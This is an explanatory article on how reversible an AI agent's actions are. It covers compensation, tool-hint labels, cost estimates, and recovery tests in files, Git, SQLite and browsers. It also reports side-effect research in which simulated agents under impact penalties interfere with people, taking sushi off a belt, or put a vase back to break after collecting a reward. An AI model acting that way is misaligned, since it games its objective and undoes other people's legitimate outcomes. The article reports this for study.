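# How reversible is an AI agent's action? Grading by cost, time and third-party cooperation

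## Why reversibility comes in degrees

An action is reversible to the extent that somebody can later undo its effects. This affects which actions an AI agent may take alone and which ones a person should approve first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling an outside service or sending a message. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Reversibility depends on the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. If an agent cancels a hotel booking for its principal, the hotel's manager can reinstate it in a minute, but a guest has to ring up and ask.

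Suppose a principal asks an agent to arrange a business trip. The agent searches for flights and hotels, checks the visa rules, and drafts an itinerary, a packing list and an expense report. Then it emails the itinerary, books the flight and the hotel, and pays. If the principal now moves the trip to another city, the searches need no undoing and the agent can delete the drafts, but the email is in other people's inboxes, the airline charges a cancellation fee, and the payment may have settled. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) used a task of this kind, with simulated tools, to study what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working.

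A reversal is any later action meant to undo an earlier one, and it can take two forms. Restoration brings back the earlier state exactly, within a stated boundary. For example, an agent that has overwritten an expense report can restore the old version from the document's history. The boundary here is the document's text, because the history is now longer. Compensation reaches a different state that the principal accepts as equivalent, as when the agent cancels an unwanted flight and the principal gets a refund less a fee. An effect is irreversible when neither form is available, as when the agent deletes the only copy of a client's records.

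A single action can have some effects that are fully reversible, some that are partly reversible and some that are irreversible. If an agent books a hotel room and then cancels, the room goes back on sale and the hotel may refund most of the money, but its staff still know that the principal meant to be in town that week.

### Compensation before AI agents

Compensation is a much older idea than the AI agent. A database transaction is a group of operations of which either all take effect or none do. Databases usually guarantee this by logging the old values and writing them back if the transaction fails. This is restoration, and it works well as long as nobody else has used the new values in the meantime. The system must therefore keep other users away from the data while the transaction runs, which can take hours.

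Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that the system can run other users' transactions in between. The system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions run to amend what was left half done. As a saga, the business trip would pair "book the flight" with "cancel the flight", and "book the hotel" with "cancel the hotel". If the hotel turns out to be full, the system cancels the flight through a new transaction, on the airline's terms, rather than restoring the airline's database to its earlier state.

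In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) later examined what such a step does and does not guarantee. They considered a transaction whose results other transactions have already read. Writing the old values back would force the system to abort those other transactions too, then any that had read from them, and so on. Compensation leaves the later work in place and undoes the original "in a semantic manner". The database ends in a consistent state, which may differ from the state it would have reached if the original transaction had never run.

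An everyday example of compensation is a customer returning goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets a full refund or store credit, but somebody must still decide whether to cancel the supplier's order and keep the customer on the list. In some cases the system can work out the compensating steps from the original program and the log, but in others a programmer has to write them beforehand. A refund and a store credit both count as compensation, but most customers would not value them equally, so we can know that compensation is possible without knowing how much of the loss it makes good.

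### Four classes of agent action

Zhai and colleagues applied this vocabulary to agents. They sort every action by its effect on the world outside the agent, which they distinguish from the agent's record of the conversation. The agent can always cut that record back to an earlier point, but it may be unable to undo what it did to the world.

| Class | Definition | Example | What a change of plan then costs |
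|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action does not change the outside world | Reading a file, searching for flights | Nothing |
| Reversible (R) | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of running the inverse, typically small |
| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee; sending an email, which it can follow with a correction | A cost above zero, which no planning can avoid once the agent has acted |
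| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment; deleting unique data without a backup | The agent cannot fully satisfy the new request |

Let exec(*a*) be the change that action *a* makes to the world, let ∘ join two changes with the right-hand one happening first, and let id be the change that leaves everything as it was. An action is reversible if some inverse *a*⁻¹ exists such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id. The formal condition for the idempotent class is exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) = exec(*a*), which requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets this condition but still changes the world. The paper's argument relies on its stricter definition in words, which requires the action to leave the world unchanged.

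Zhai and colleagues conclude from these classes that an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility, so even a better planner cannot unsend an email. The proof is short because each case follows from the definitions. Deciding which class an action belongs to is harder, because the definitions depend on two terms that are matters of degree. A compensation must lead to an "acceptable" state, and an action becomes irreversible once compensating for it is "prohibitive". A booking with a 5% cancellation fee is presumably compensable. If the fee is 100%, there is a strong case for calling the booking irreversible, but the paper gives no threshold between the two.

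The reversibility ratio, which they compute to summarize a whole task, has the same problem. It is the number of available tools in classes I and R divided by the total number of available tools. An agent with eight tools, six of which search or edit drafts, has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio is the same whether the other two tools make bookings that the principal can cancel for a few dollars or send payments that nobody can recover. It also doesn't depend on how often the agent calls each tool.

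### What a yes-or-no label loses

Four classes are still much more informative than two. Suppose a company tags each of its travel agent's actions as reversible or irreversible. If "reversible" means that exact restoration is possible, then emailing the itinerary, booking a room with free date changes and deleting the client records all count as irreversible. The agent has to ask about each of them, and the person who approves the requests sees no difference between a trivial one and a grave one. If "reversible" means that something can be done afterwards, the bookings count as reversible, as drafts do, and the agent may make any of them without asking.

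An agent might book either of two hotel rooms, each priced at $900 (the figures are invented). The principal can cancel the first for $20 until the evening before arrival, while the second hotel refunds only $100. Both bookings are reversible under the looser meaning, but a mistake with the second costs $800, forty times as much as with the first. A two-valued label also can't record the deadline. Once it passes, the principal can no longer cancel the first booking for $20, although the agent has done nothing further and the tool is the same.

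Reversibility also depends on the circumstances when the agent calls a tool. An agent can undo creating a file by deleting it, but it can restore a deleted file only if someone kept the contents. A backup taken a minute earlier makes an otherwise irreversible deletion reversible, so any fixed label on the delete tool will be wrong for some calls.

### The tool hints of the Model Context Protocol

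Labels of this fixed kind are in daily use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, and the application in which the agent runs, the client, calls them. Since March 2025 the standard has let servers attach hints about how a tool behaves. Its maintainers, in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on these annotations, set out the four hints that take a yes or a no:

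- The read-only hint indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified. The default is no.
- The destructive hint applies to tools that do modify something, and indicates whether the change may destroy as opposed to merely add. The default is yes.
- The idempotent hint indicates whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. The default is no. This is a different property from the idempotent class of Zhai and colleagues, whose members change nothing at all.
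- The open-world hint indicates whether the tool deals with outside entities. The default is yes.

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume the worst about a tool without hints. The maintainers report that many servers supply no hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients most commonly use hints to decide when to interrupt the user. A client may run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but show a confirmation box before running a destructive one.

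None of the four hints measures reversibility, and even the closest, the destructive hint, can be misleading. Overwriting a file under version control is destructive but easy to undo. Posting a message in public only adds something, but it can't be fully undone once people have read it. On the business trip, the tools for emailing the itinerary, booking the room that costs $20 to cancel, and booking the other room could truthfully have identical values on all four hints: not read-only, not destructive, unsafe to repeat, and open-world. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that the hints do not directly specify an inverse, the authority to restore, the cost of compensation, or how long the means of recovery last. It also proposes a scale of five classes, R0 to R4, onto which the hints map imperfectly.

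Hints can also be false, since a server can declare a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's developer reference, *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked what use a client could make of information it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers advise developers to use sandboxes and network controls for actual guarantees.

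By March 2026, contributors had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, four of them about trust, sensitive data, secrets or unsafe output. The working group on annotations also has on its agenda whether clients should evaluate some annotations at the time of the call. For reversibility, this matters more than another yes-or-no field would, because only at that time can a server determine whether a backup exists or when a cancellation deadline falls.

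### How often agents act irreversibly

The largest count so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026 it published an analysis of 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from the traffic of customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

Claude classified the calls. Anthropic checked the results against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting customers' calls by hand. The researchers also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and they believe that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations. The mix of work very likely lowers the figure, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and a long coding job with hundreds of small file edits adds far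 more calls to the sample than a short job that ends in a payment.

Whether a sent email is reversible depends on the definition. Anthropic classes it as irreversible, while Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because they count a follow-up correction as an acceptable repair. Both positions are reasonable, since a correction will often still give the principal a satisfactory result, but nothing can undo the customer's having read the message. Reclassifying emails would change the 0.8% figure even if agents' actions stayed the same.

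A rate per call can also mislead readers about whole tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of hundred-call tasks would include at least one irreversible action. Calls are surely not independent, and Anthropic could not link the calls in this sample into sessions, so the true share is unknown. It could be well below 55% if irreversible actions cluster in a few kinds of work.

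The larger gap is in the remaining 99.2%, a single category that treats reading a file the same as any change that Claude judged somebody could undo, whatever the cost or delay. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of this category. A company needs that breakdown to decide what its agent may do without asking first. For each action, it has to establish what the reversal costs, how long it takes, what harm happens in the meantime, what loss remains afterwards, and who besides the principal must agree to it.

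## What counts as restoring the earlier state

Before anyone can estimate what a reversal costs, they need to know whether it will bring back the earlier state or only make up for the change. Waghmare and Sufi put an action in their class R1, "restorable", only if it meets three conditions:

- A full record of the prior state exists where the principal can reach it, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
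- The principal already has the authority to write that state back, without another person stepping in.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an agent overwrites its principal's private notes in a folder that keeps no old versions. The principal can write to the file and nobody else has seen it, but the old text no longer exists anywhere.

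Suppose the agent withdraws a draft expense claim in a system where only the finance department can reopen withdrawn claims. The audit log holds the whole claim and nobody has looked at it yet, but the principal has to ask finance to reopen the claim.

Suppose the agent publishes a page of unreleased prices on the company's website. The site keeps the former page and the principal can restore it in a minute, but a customer has already read the prices. Waghmare and Sufi therefore place any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, their irreversible class, even if the principal can delete the stored message.

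### The boundary of effects

Nobody can restore an earlier state exactly. By the time the principal gets an old expense report back, an hour has passed and the disk holds different bytes. Sunstein (2010) acknowledges in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows.

Whether an action can be reversed always depends on a boundary of effects, a declared list of what has to match the earlier state, such as the text of an expense report. If everything had to match, every action that changes anything would be irreversible, and the word would no longer help a principal tell a harmless edit from the loss of a client's records. Manson (2007) separates a thermodynamic sense of "irreversible" from a medical and an economic one, each with its own field of application. Every such action is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, but a principal wants to know whether the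 things that matter will come back.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty for agents in small grid worlds. In one world, a box stands between the agent and its goal. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push it back later, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. If it pushes the box into a corner, the box stays there for good. Let R(*x*; *y*) be the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state *x* to state *y*. A simple penalty for irreversibility is 1 − R(*c*; *b*), where *c* is the current state and *b* is the state to compare it with. A state includes the agent's position, so the original state is out of reach after either push. The penalty is therefore 1 both times and gives the agent no reason to avoid the corner.

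Their remedy keeps the whole state inside the boundary but measures how much the agent has lost:

d(*c*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*c*; *s*), 0), summed over every state *s* in the set *S*.

The formula averages the drop in the agent's chance of ever reaching each state, counting any gain as zero. If the push to the right put 5 of 100 states out of reach and the push into the corner put 60 (invented figures), the penalties would be 0.05 and 0.60. This works in a grid world, where a program can list the states. Nobody can list every state of an office's email, files and bank accounts, so a declared boundary is more practical there.

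### Who draws the boundary

The boundary largely determines whether a reversal counts as exact, and the vendor often sets it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. The snapshots cover edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes it makes through shell commands, most edits by subagents (further agents that do part of the work), or most changes from outside the session. A restore also skips symbolic and hard links (extra names for a file that may be stored elsewhere) and displays a warning about them.

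Suppose the agent edits two files and runs a command that deletes a folder. Restoring code and conversation undoes the edits and returns the conversation to a point before the deletion, but the folder is still missing. Anthropic documents these gaps and advises users to keep a permanent history in a version-control system such as Git, but a user who sees only the menu entry "Restore code" could easily expect the folder to come back too.

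A boundary around the agent's own records leaves out even more, because it excludes everything the agent did to other systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how this can lead to duplicate payments. After a restore, an agent tends to produce slightly different requests from the ones it sent before, so an outside service can mistake a retried payment for a new one. To prevent this, the system has to record which irreversible effects have already happened and replay the record instead of sending the requests again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any rollback mechanism.

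Even a sensible boundary can leave out something important. In their database experiments, Waghmare and Sufi compared tables and rows but not the layout of the database file. They used SQLite, which has a setting that overwrites deleted content with zeros, but according to its documentation this setting is normally off. If an agent copies a client's passport number into the wrong database and then deletes the row, the tables and rows match their earlier state, but the number may still be in the file. This is usually harmless, unless the principal later sends the file to someone else.

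A vendor can state what its mechanism restores, but it has no authority to decide that the remaining effects don't matter. The principal can decide this for effects on the principal. The passport number is a harder case because the client bears the risk and will probably never be told about the boundary.

Environmental scientists face a similar problem with time. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 articles that made substantive use of these concepts, 74.7% of which did not explicitly define them. The melting of an ice sheet may be reversible over geological time, but species that die out in the meantime will not return. Buhr and colleagues therefore ask authors to state the timescale of interest and whose interest it reflects. It is reasonable to ask the same of anyone who claims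 that an agent's action can be undone.

If an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the calendar may email everyone invited. In their specification, Waghmare and Sufi grade such an action by whether the principal can recover the calendar entry, and treat the emails as incidental. Someone who counts the emails as disclosure would grade the action as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi kept their convention but acknowledge that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

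If the parties declare the boundary before the action runs, nobody can shrink it afterwards to fit what the reversal restored. They may still have to reopen it if someone later finds other affected items. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change their own memory and skills, notes that a rollback is complete only for the affected items that someone has discovered. It recommends letting users, operators and auditors challenge a recovery and start it again.

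### Restoring a file after a colleague has edited it

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether several reversals restored what they were supposed to. They used only synthetic material and chose cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so their counts show that an outcome can occur, but not how often it does in practice.

The file experiment used four text fixtures with different character sets and line endings. Each was tested in four scenarios under three recovery policies, for a total of 48 observations. The first policy writes back the whole saved copy, even if the file has changed since the agent's edit. The second writes it back only if the file hasn't changed since that edit. The third is a three-way merge, which tries to remove the agent's edit while keeping other people's edits.

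| After the agent's edit | Whole snapshot | Unchanged-only | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Defers | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Defers | Defers |

All four fixtures in each cell gave the same result. "Defers" means the policy leaves the file as it is, including the agent's mistake, until a person deals with it. In the fourth scenario, no saved copy was available, so the system withheld the agent's edit in all twelve observations.

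The middle row is easiest to follow with an example, again from the business trip:

1. Before the agent acts, the system saves a copy of the shared itinerary. One paragraph gives the client meeting as 10:00 and another gives dinner as 19:00.
2. The agent wrongly changes the meeting to 11:00.
3. A colleague learns that the restaurant has moved the booking, and correctly changes dinner to 20:00.
4. The principal notices the wrong meeting time and asks for a reversal. The file now has the meeting at 11:00 and dinner at 20:00.

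The whole-snapshot policy restores the saved copy, which has the meeting at 10:00 and dinner at 19:00. This removes the agent's mistake but also the colleague's correction, so the team will arrive an hour early for dinner. If the principal checks the reversal by comparing the file with the saved copy, the two will match and the check will miss the lost correction.

The unchanged-only policy compares the current file with the version the agent left. They differ, so it does nothing. The colleague's work is safe, but the wrong meeting time remains until somebody corrects it.

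A three-way merge can start from the agent's version, with the meeting at 11:00 and dinner at 19:00, and compare it with the other two. The saved copy differs only in the meeting time, and the current file only in the dinner time. Since these changes don't overlap, the merge applies both and produces the right itinerary, with the meeting at 10:00 and dinner at 20:00. If the colleague had edited the meeting line instead, perhaps to add a room number, the changes would overlap and the merge would leave the conflict for someone to resolve.

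Waghmare and Sufi did not test simultaneous writers; in their experiment, the later writer always finished before the recovery began. In a real shared document, a colleague might save a change between the policy's check and its write, and the reversal could then erase that change even under a cautious policy. The test set-up also supplied the recovery methods, because their classifier only grades actions and does not make backups or merges.

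### Undo commands in Git and SQLite

Programmers use Git to record successive states of a project, called commits. Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 scenarios, with two text fixtures each. When they repeated the whole set, all 32 observations were the same. For Git, the state they considered included the latest commit on the branch, the files, the staging area (where a user prepares the next commit) and the markers of an unfinished merge. It excluded some of Git's internal records, such as timestamps and the log of where a branch has pointed.

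The documented way to undo a commit is a soft reset, which moves the branch back and, according to Git's manual, leaves the files and the staging area unchanged. After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything inside the boundary with both fixtures.

The soft reset failed to restore the earlier state when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. While a user is merging two lines of work, Git keeps a marker called MERGE_HEAD, which records the commits being merged (Git's documentation) and makes the user's next commit a merge commit (Git's page on merging). With both fixtures, the soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files but lost this marker and two related ones.

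A principal who opened the files would find nothing wrong, but the next commit would be an ordinary one. The project's history would therefore not record that the two lines of work had been merged, and a later merge might well raise the same conflicts again. The paper's draft registry had labelled the commit tool as restorable. The paper concludes that this label needs a condition for unfinished merges, though another recovery procedure might still succeed.

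A contributor's later commit caused a different failure. The undo command in effect goes back one commit from the latest, which by then was the contributor's. With both fixtures, the command took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's mistake in place, though the contributor's file stayed on the disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest deferred the undo and kept the contributor's commit.

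In SQLite, an agent can undo creating a table by dropping it. For a plain table, this restored the original tables and rows exactly. When a column used the AUTOINCREMENT option, which numbers new rows automatically, dropping the table left behind an empty internal table that SQLite creates to keep track of the numbers. In the test suite of SQLite (2004), an attempt to drop this internal table returns an error. Few principals would mind the leftover table. Waghmare and Sufi class creating a table as compensable because the reversal leaves a small difference that the principal can accept.

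The result was more serious when another user had added a row to the new table before the agent reversed its change. With both fixtures, dropping the table returned the database exactly to its starting state but erased that user's row.

In a contrasting test, the agent had wrongly changed a value in an existing row. The reversal procedure saved the old value beforehand and wrote it back only if the agent's value was still there. When another user had meanwhile edited a different row, the reversal corrected the agent's mistake and kept the other user's edit, so the database did not match its starting state. When the other user had edited the same row, the reversal left the later value in place.

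Checking only whether the starting state has returned would therefore pass the reversal that destroyed a user's row and fail the one that removed only the mistaken effect. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a good reversal has to pass two separate tests, removing the mistaken effect and preserving legitimate later work. Their three conditions do not clearly guarantee that later work is preserved. If a colleague counts as an outsider, the colleague's edit already rules out exact restoration. But if the whole team counts as inside the boundary, all three conditions can hold while a restore deletes the colleague's work.

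### Closed browser tabs

Sometimes the full record of the prior state depends on software that neither the agent nor the principal controls. For example, an agent that closes a browser tab may discard a half-written message. Recovering it depends on how the web page stores drafts, which browser is running, and how the user tries to restore the page.

Waghmare and Sufi tried five kinds of editor with two synthetic drafts each. Four were plain text boxes. One saved nothing, one saved to storage tied to the tab, one saved every change to the browser's longer-lasting local storage, and one saved only the first edit there. The fifth was a rich-text editor that saved nothing. They ran 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, then repeated them all with the same results.

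| Editor | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, saves nothing | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box, saves to the tab | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box, saves every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box, saves the first edit only | First edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
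| Rich-text editor, unsaved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The same agent action caused anything from no loss to the loss of the whole draft. When Chromium or Firefox was restarted instead, text boxes that saved every change kept the full draft under the same user profile, but no text came back in any text box under a separate profile.

The differences between the browsers call for some caution, because Safari was tested through its normal interface and the other two ran without a visible window. An empty editor also doesn't prove that the text is gone for good, since another recovery method might find it. But the label "closing a tab" clearly doesn't give an agent enough information to decide whether to close one. The agent would need to know whether this particular page has saved the draft, or save the text itself first.

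### Which state a reversal should aim for

A reversal needs a different target if returning to the starting state can destroy later work. Krakovna and colleagues studied this question in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But when the researchers penalized any departure from the starting state that the agent could no longer reverse, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would have been out of reach once the person had eaten it. An agent that aims for the starting state therefore has a reason to undo or prevent changes made by other people, which *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this literature, calls the interference problem.

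The alternative is to aim for the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing. In the itinerary example, the colleague would still have moved dinner, so the target state has the meeting at 10:00 and dinner at 20:00, which is what the merge produced.

This target also causes problems if the agent applies it to everything it did. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent penalized for departing from that outcome collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. *Low impact agency* raises the related worry that an agent may reverse its actions as far as it can without considering the harm the reversal does. The agent should therefore reverse only the mistaken effect and leave its useful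 work in place.

Later work may also depend on the mistake. Suppose the colleague had moved dinner to 20:00 because the itinerary showed the meeting at 11:00 and an earlier dinner looked too tight. The merge keeps the 20:00 dinner because the two edits are in different paragraphs, but the reason for moving it is gone. Korth and his co-authors faced the same problem in databases, when other transactions have already read the results of the one to be undone.

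*REVISE* (2026) addresses part of this problem for agents whose instructions change during a task. The system of Zhai and colleagues goes back to the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions, while *REVISE* tracks which steps used which results and can keep later steps when it can prove that they are still valid. This requires a record of dependencies, which an agent's workflow can keep but a shared itinerary rarely has, so someone would have to ask the colleague why dinner moved.

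## What a reversal costs

The reversal cost, C, is the money and labour spent on reversing an action, plus any work discarded in the process. It excludes harm done before the mistake is reversed and loss that remains afterwards, which need separate estimates. Asking a colleague why a dinner moved takes two people a few minutes, but many reversals take far more.

Suppose an agent books a €400 flight for the wrong day, and the ticket is useless to the principal (the prices are invented). The airline keeps an €80 cancellation fee and refunds the other €320. An assistant spends half an hour finding the booking, cancelling it and checking that the refund arrives, and that time costs €15. The reversal therefore costs €80 + €15 = €95.

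The price of the right flight isn't part of C, because the principal would have had to buy that ticket anyway. If the fare has gone up in the meantime, the increase is harm from the delay. Anyone who counts the €80 in C shouldn't count it again as a loss that remains after the reversal.

### Who pays for each part

Reversal cost has four components, which can fall on different people.

| Component | In the flight example | Who bears it |
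|---|---|---|
| Fees and unrefunded money | The €80 cancellation fee | The principal |
| Labour | Half an hour of the assistant's time, plus any work at the airline | The assistant's employer and the airline |
| Computing | The agent's use of a language model and a booking service, perhaps a few cents | Whoever pays for the agent |
| Discarded work | Plans that a colleague has built on the wrong date | The colleague, or the colleague's employer |

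The €95 covers only the first two, because the computing cost is negligible and nobody has made plans that depend on the booking yet. Suppose instead that a colleague has spent two hours, at €40 an hour, arranging meetings for the wrong day. If the principal can't travel that day, the meetings were never going to happen, and the wasted €80 is harm from the mistake itself. If the principal can travel that day, the meetings would have gone ahead, and cancelling the flight is what wastes the €80. The reversal then costs a company that employs everyone involved €95 plus €80, or €175.

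A cost to the principal can be income for someone else. The airline receives the €80 and can set it against its handling costs and the risk that the seat stays empty. When cancellation is free, however, the other party may lose money. An agent could book three hotel rooms and cancel two just before the free-cancellation deadline. Its principal would pay nothing for the cancellations, but the hotels may have turned other guests away.

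Anyone who reports C therefore has to say whose costs it includes. If a company counts only its own costs, many of its agent's actions will look cheap to reverse, because other people do the work.

### Absolute cost and share of the stake

The €95 is about 24% of M, the full €400 the principal would lose by never reversing the booking. Mistakes can rank differently by absolute cost than by share of M, as three invented cases show.

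| Mistaken purchase | Loss if never reversed (M) | Reversal cost (C) | C as a share of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train ticket with a full refund, but €15 of labour | €12 | €15 | 125% |
| Flight | €400 | €95 | 24% |
| Venue for a company event | €50,000 | €2,500 | 5% |

By share, the venue is the easiest of the three to reverse, but reversing it costs the most. Absolute cost is the right measure when the principal wants to know how much a single mistake can hurt, for example when setting a spending limit. It also has to be compared with the principal's means, since €95 matters more to a student than to a bank.

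The share is more useful for comparing the terms of similar purchases or forecasting costs over many of them. If an agent spends €100,000 a year on flights with these terms and gets 2% of them wrong, it will make about five mistakes, and reversing them will cost about €475.

The stake should be M rather than the price of the action. Deleting a client's records costs nothing, so a share of the price would be meaningless.

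A share above 100% means that reversing the action costs more than living with it. The railway refunds the train ticket in full, but a sensible principal would still write off the €12 because the labour of claiming it costs more. That labour costs about the same however small the purchase, so small mistakes can be irreversible in practice even on generous terms. An agent can also repeat a small mistake very quickly. A thousand wrong train tickets cost €12,000, which easily justifies spending an afternoon on one bulk refund claim.

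### The gap between purchase and resale price

Economists have studied the same problem for firms that buy equipment. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1996) say an investment has costly reversibility when a firm can sell capital only for less than the price of buying it. The larger the gap between the two prices, the less reversible the investment is. With no gap, the firm can reverse the investment for free, and if nobody will pay anything for the equipment, the investment is completely irreversible.

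Their solution uses the user cost of capital, roughly what it costs a firm to use a unit of equipment for a period. When the two prices differ, there is a higher user cost for buying (c_U) and a lower one for selling (c_L). The firm should buy when another unit would bring in more than c_U, sell when its last unit brings in less than c_L, and do nothing in between.

The flight has a similar range. Cancelling the €400 ticket recovers €305, the €320 refund less €15 of labour. If the principal can rearrange some meetings so that the wrong flight is still worth €350, keeping it loses €50 and cancelling it loses €95. For any value between €305 and €400, the principal wouldn't have bought the ticket but shouldn't cancel it either. A higher reversal cost widens this range. Counting reversals of an agent's actions will therefore miss the mistakes that people noticed and decided to accept.

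Even a small gap between purchase and resale prices may matter. In a 1995 working paper, Abel and Eberly report a quantitative analysis in which a small gap put firms' user costs of capital closer to those under complete irreversibility than to those under free reversal. The analysis concerns firms that keep adjusting their capital as conditions change, so it doesn't carry over directly to a single plane ticket, but it is still a reason not to treat a 5% cancellation fee as zero.

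Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, work out how much an easier reversal is worth. In their model, a firm buys capital in one period, and learns in the next how profitable it is. The chance to resell is a put option, meaning a right to sell at a known price. Let *q* be the value to the firm of one more unit of capital now, and b_L the later resale price. Then

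∂*q*/∂b_L = γF(e_L),

where F(e_L) is the probability that conditions turn out bad enough for the firm to sell, and γ converts later money into today's. In words, an extra euro of resale price is worth a euro times the chance that the firm will need it. If there is a one-in-five chance that the principal will cancel a flight, a €10 cut in the cancellation fee is worth about €2 at the time of booking.

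The same paper explains why resale prices can collapse just when firms want to sell. When a steel company wants to sell a plant because the steel market is depressed, other steel companies are in the same position. Office furniture holds its value better because firms in other industries can use it. An agent's principal who has a hotel room booked for a conference could face the same problem as the steel company. If the organisers cancel the conference, hundreds of guests will try to pass on their rooms at once, and an estimate of C based on ordinary cancellations would be too low.

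### Why waiting can be worth money

Reversal cost also affects whether the agent should act now or wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced an argument for waiting that economists now call quasi-option value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government can preserve or convert to farmland. Converting the forest now rules out preserving it later, but a preserved forest can still be converted. If the government will soon learn how valuable the forest is, it can wait and convert the forest only if its value is low. Quasi-option value is how much more the government can expect to gain by waiting than by committing now to the better of the two options.

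The flight can serve as a two-period example. A ticket costs €400 today and will cost €450 tomorrow. The trip is worth €600 if a client meeting goes ahead and nothing otherwise. There is an 80% chance that it will, and the client will confirm tomorrow morning. If the agent books today, the expected value is

0.8 × (€600 − €400) − 0.2 × C = €160 − 0.2C,

where C is what the principal loses if the meeting is off. For a ticket with no refund, this is the whole fare.

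| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Book today, no refund | €160 − 0.2 × €400 | €80 |
| Wait for the client's answer | 0.8 × (€600 − €450) | €120 |
| Book today, reversal cost of €95 | €160 − 0.2 × €95 | €141 |

If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should wait. Booking today has an expected value of €80, which is better than the €0 from never booking, but waiting is worth €120. The quasi-option value is therefore €120 − €80 = €40. If the ticket is refundable, the agent should book today. Booking today and waiting are equally good when the reversal cost is €200.

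Waiting helps only if the principal learns something by it. If the client won't answer until after the flight has left, waiting a day only raises the fare, and the expected value falls from €80 to 0.8 × €600 − €450 = €30. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. That isn't always true of an agent's work, because some clients will confirm a meeting only once they hear that the visitor has booked a flight. The principal then learns nothing by waiting, and a booking that is cheap to cancel is a good way to find out whether the meeting will happen.

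The OECD chapter's example treats conversion as final, but the chapter acknowledges that in practice there are "many gradations of irreversibility", since a second forest can grow where the first one stood. It also acknowledges that waiting can do permanent damage, as it may with global warming. While an agent waits to book the flight, another passenger might buy the last seat.

### Adaptation cost

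A long task is harder to price than a single booking, because one change of plan can affect many earlier steps. Zhai and colleagues call the price of absorbing such a change the adaptation cost. Suppose the agent has completed *n* steps when the user revises the request. It goes back to some step *k*, deals with the effects of everything after *k*, and continues from there under the new instructions. Then

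adaptation cost = C_comp(*k*+1, …, *n*) + C_waste(*k*+1, …, *n*).

The first term is the cost of the compensating actions and the second is the cost of the abandoned work. Both are in abstract units, and the theory works for any measure of cost that adds up across steps.

Part of this cost is unavoidable, since no planner can remove the €80 fee once the agent has booked the wrong flight. Zhai and colleagues say that the only way to reduce such costs is to change the tools, by adding cancellation functions, making actions reversible by default, or restructuring the work so that irreversible steps come later. This is true once the agent has acted, but before then a good planner can greatly reduce them too, for example by choosing to book late.

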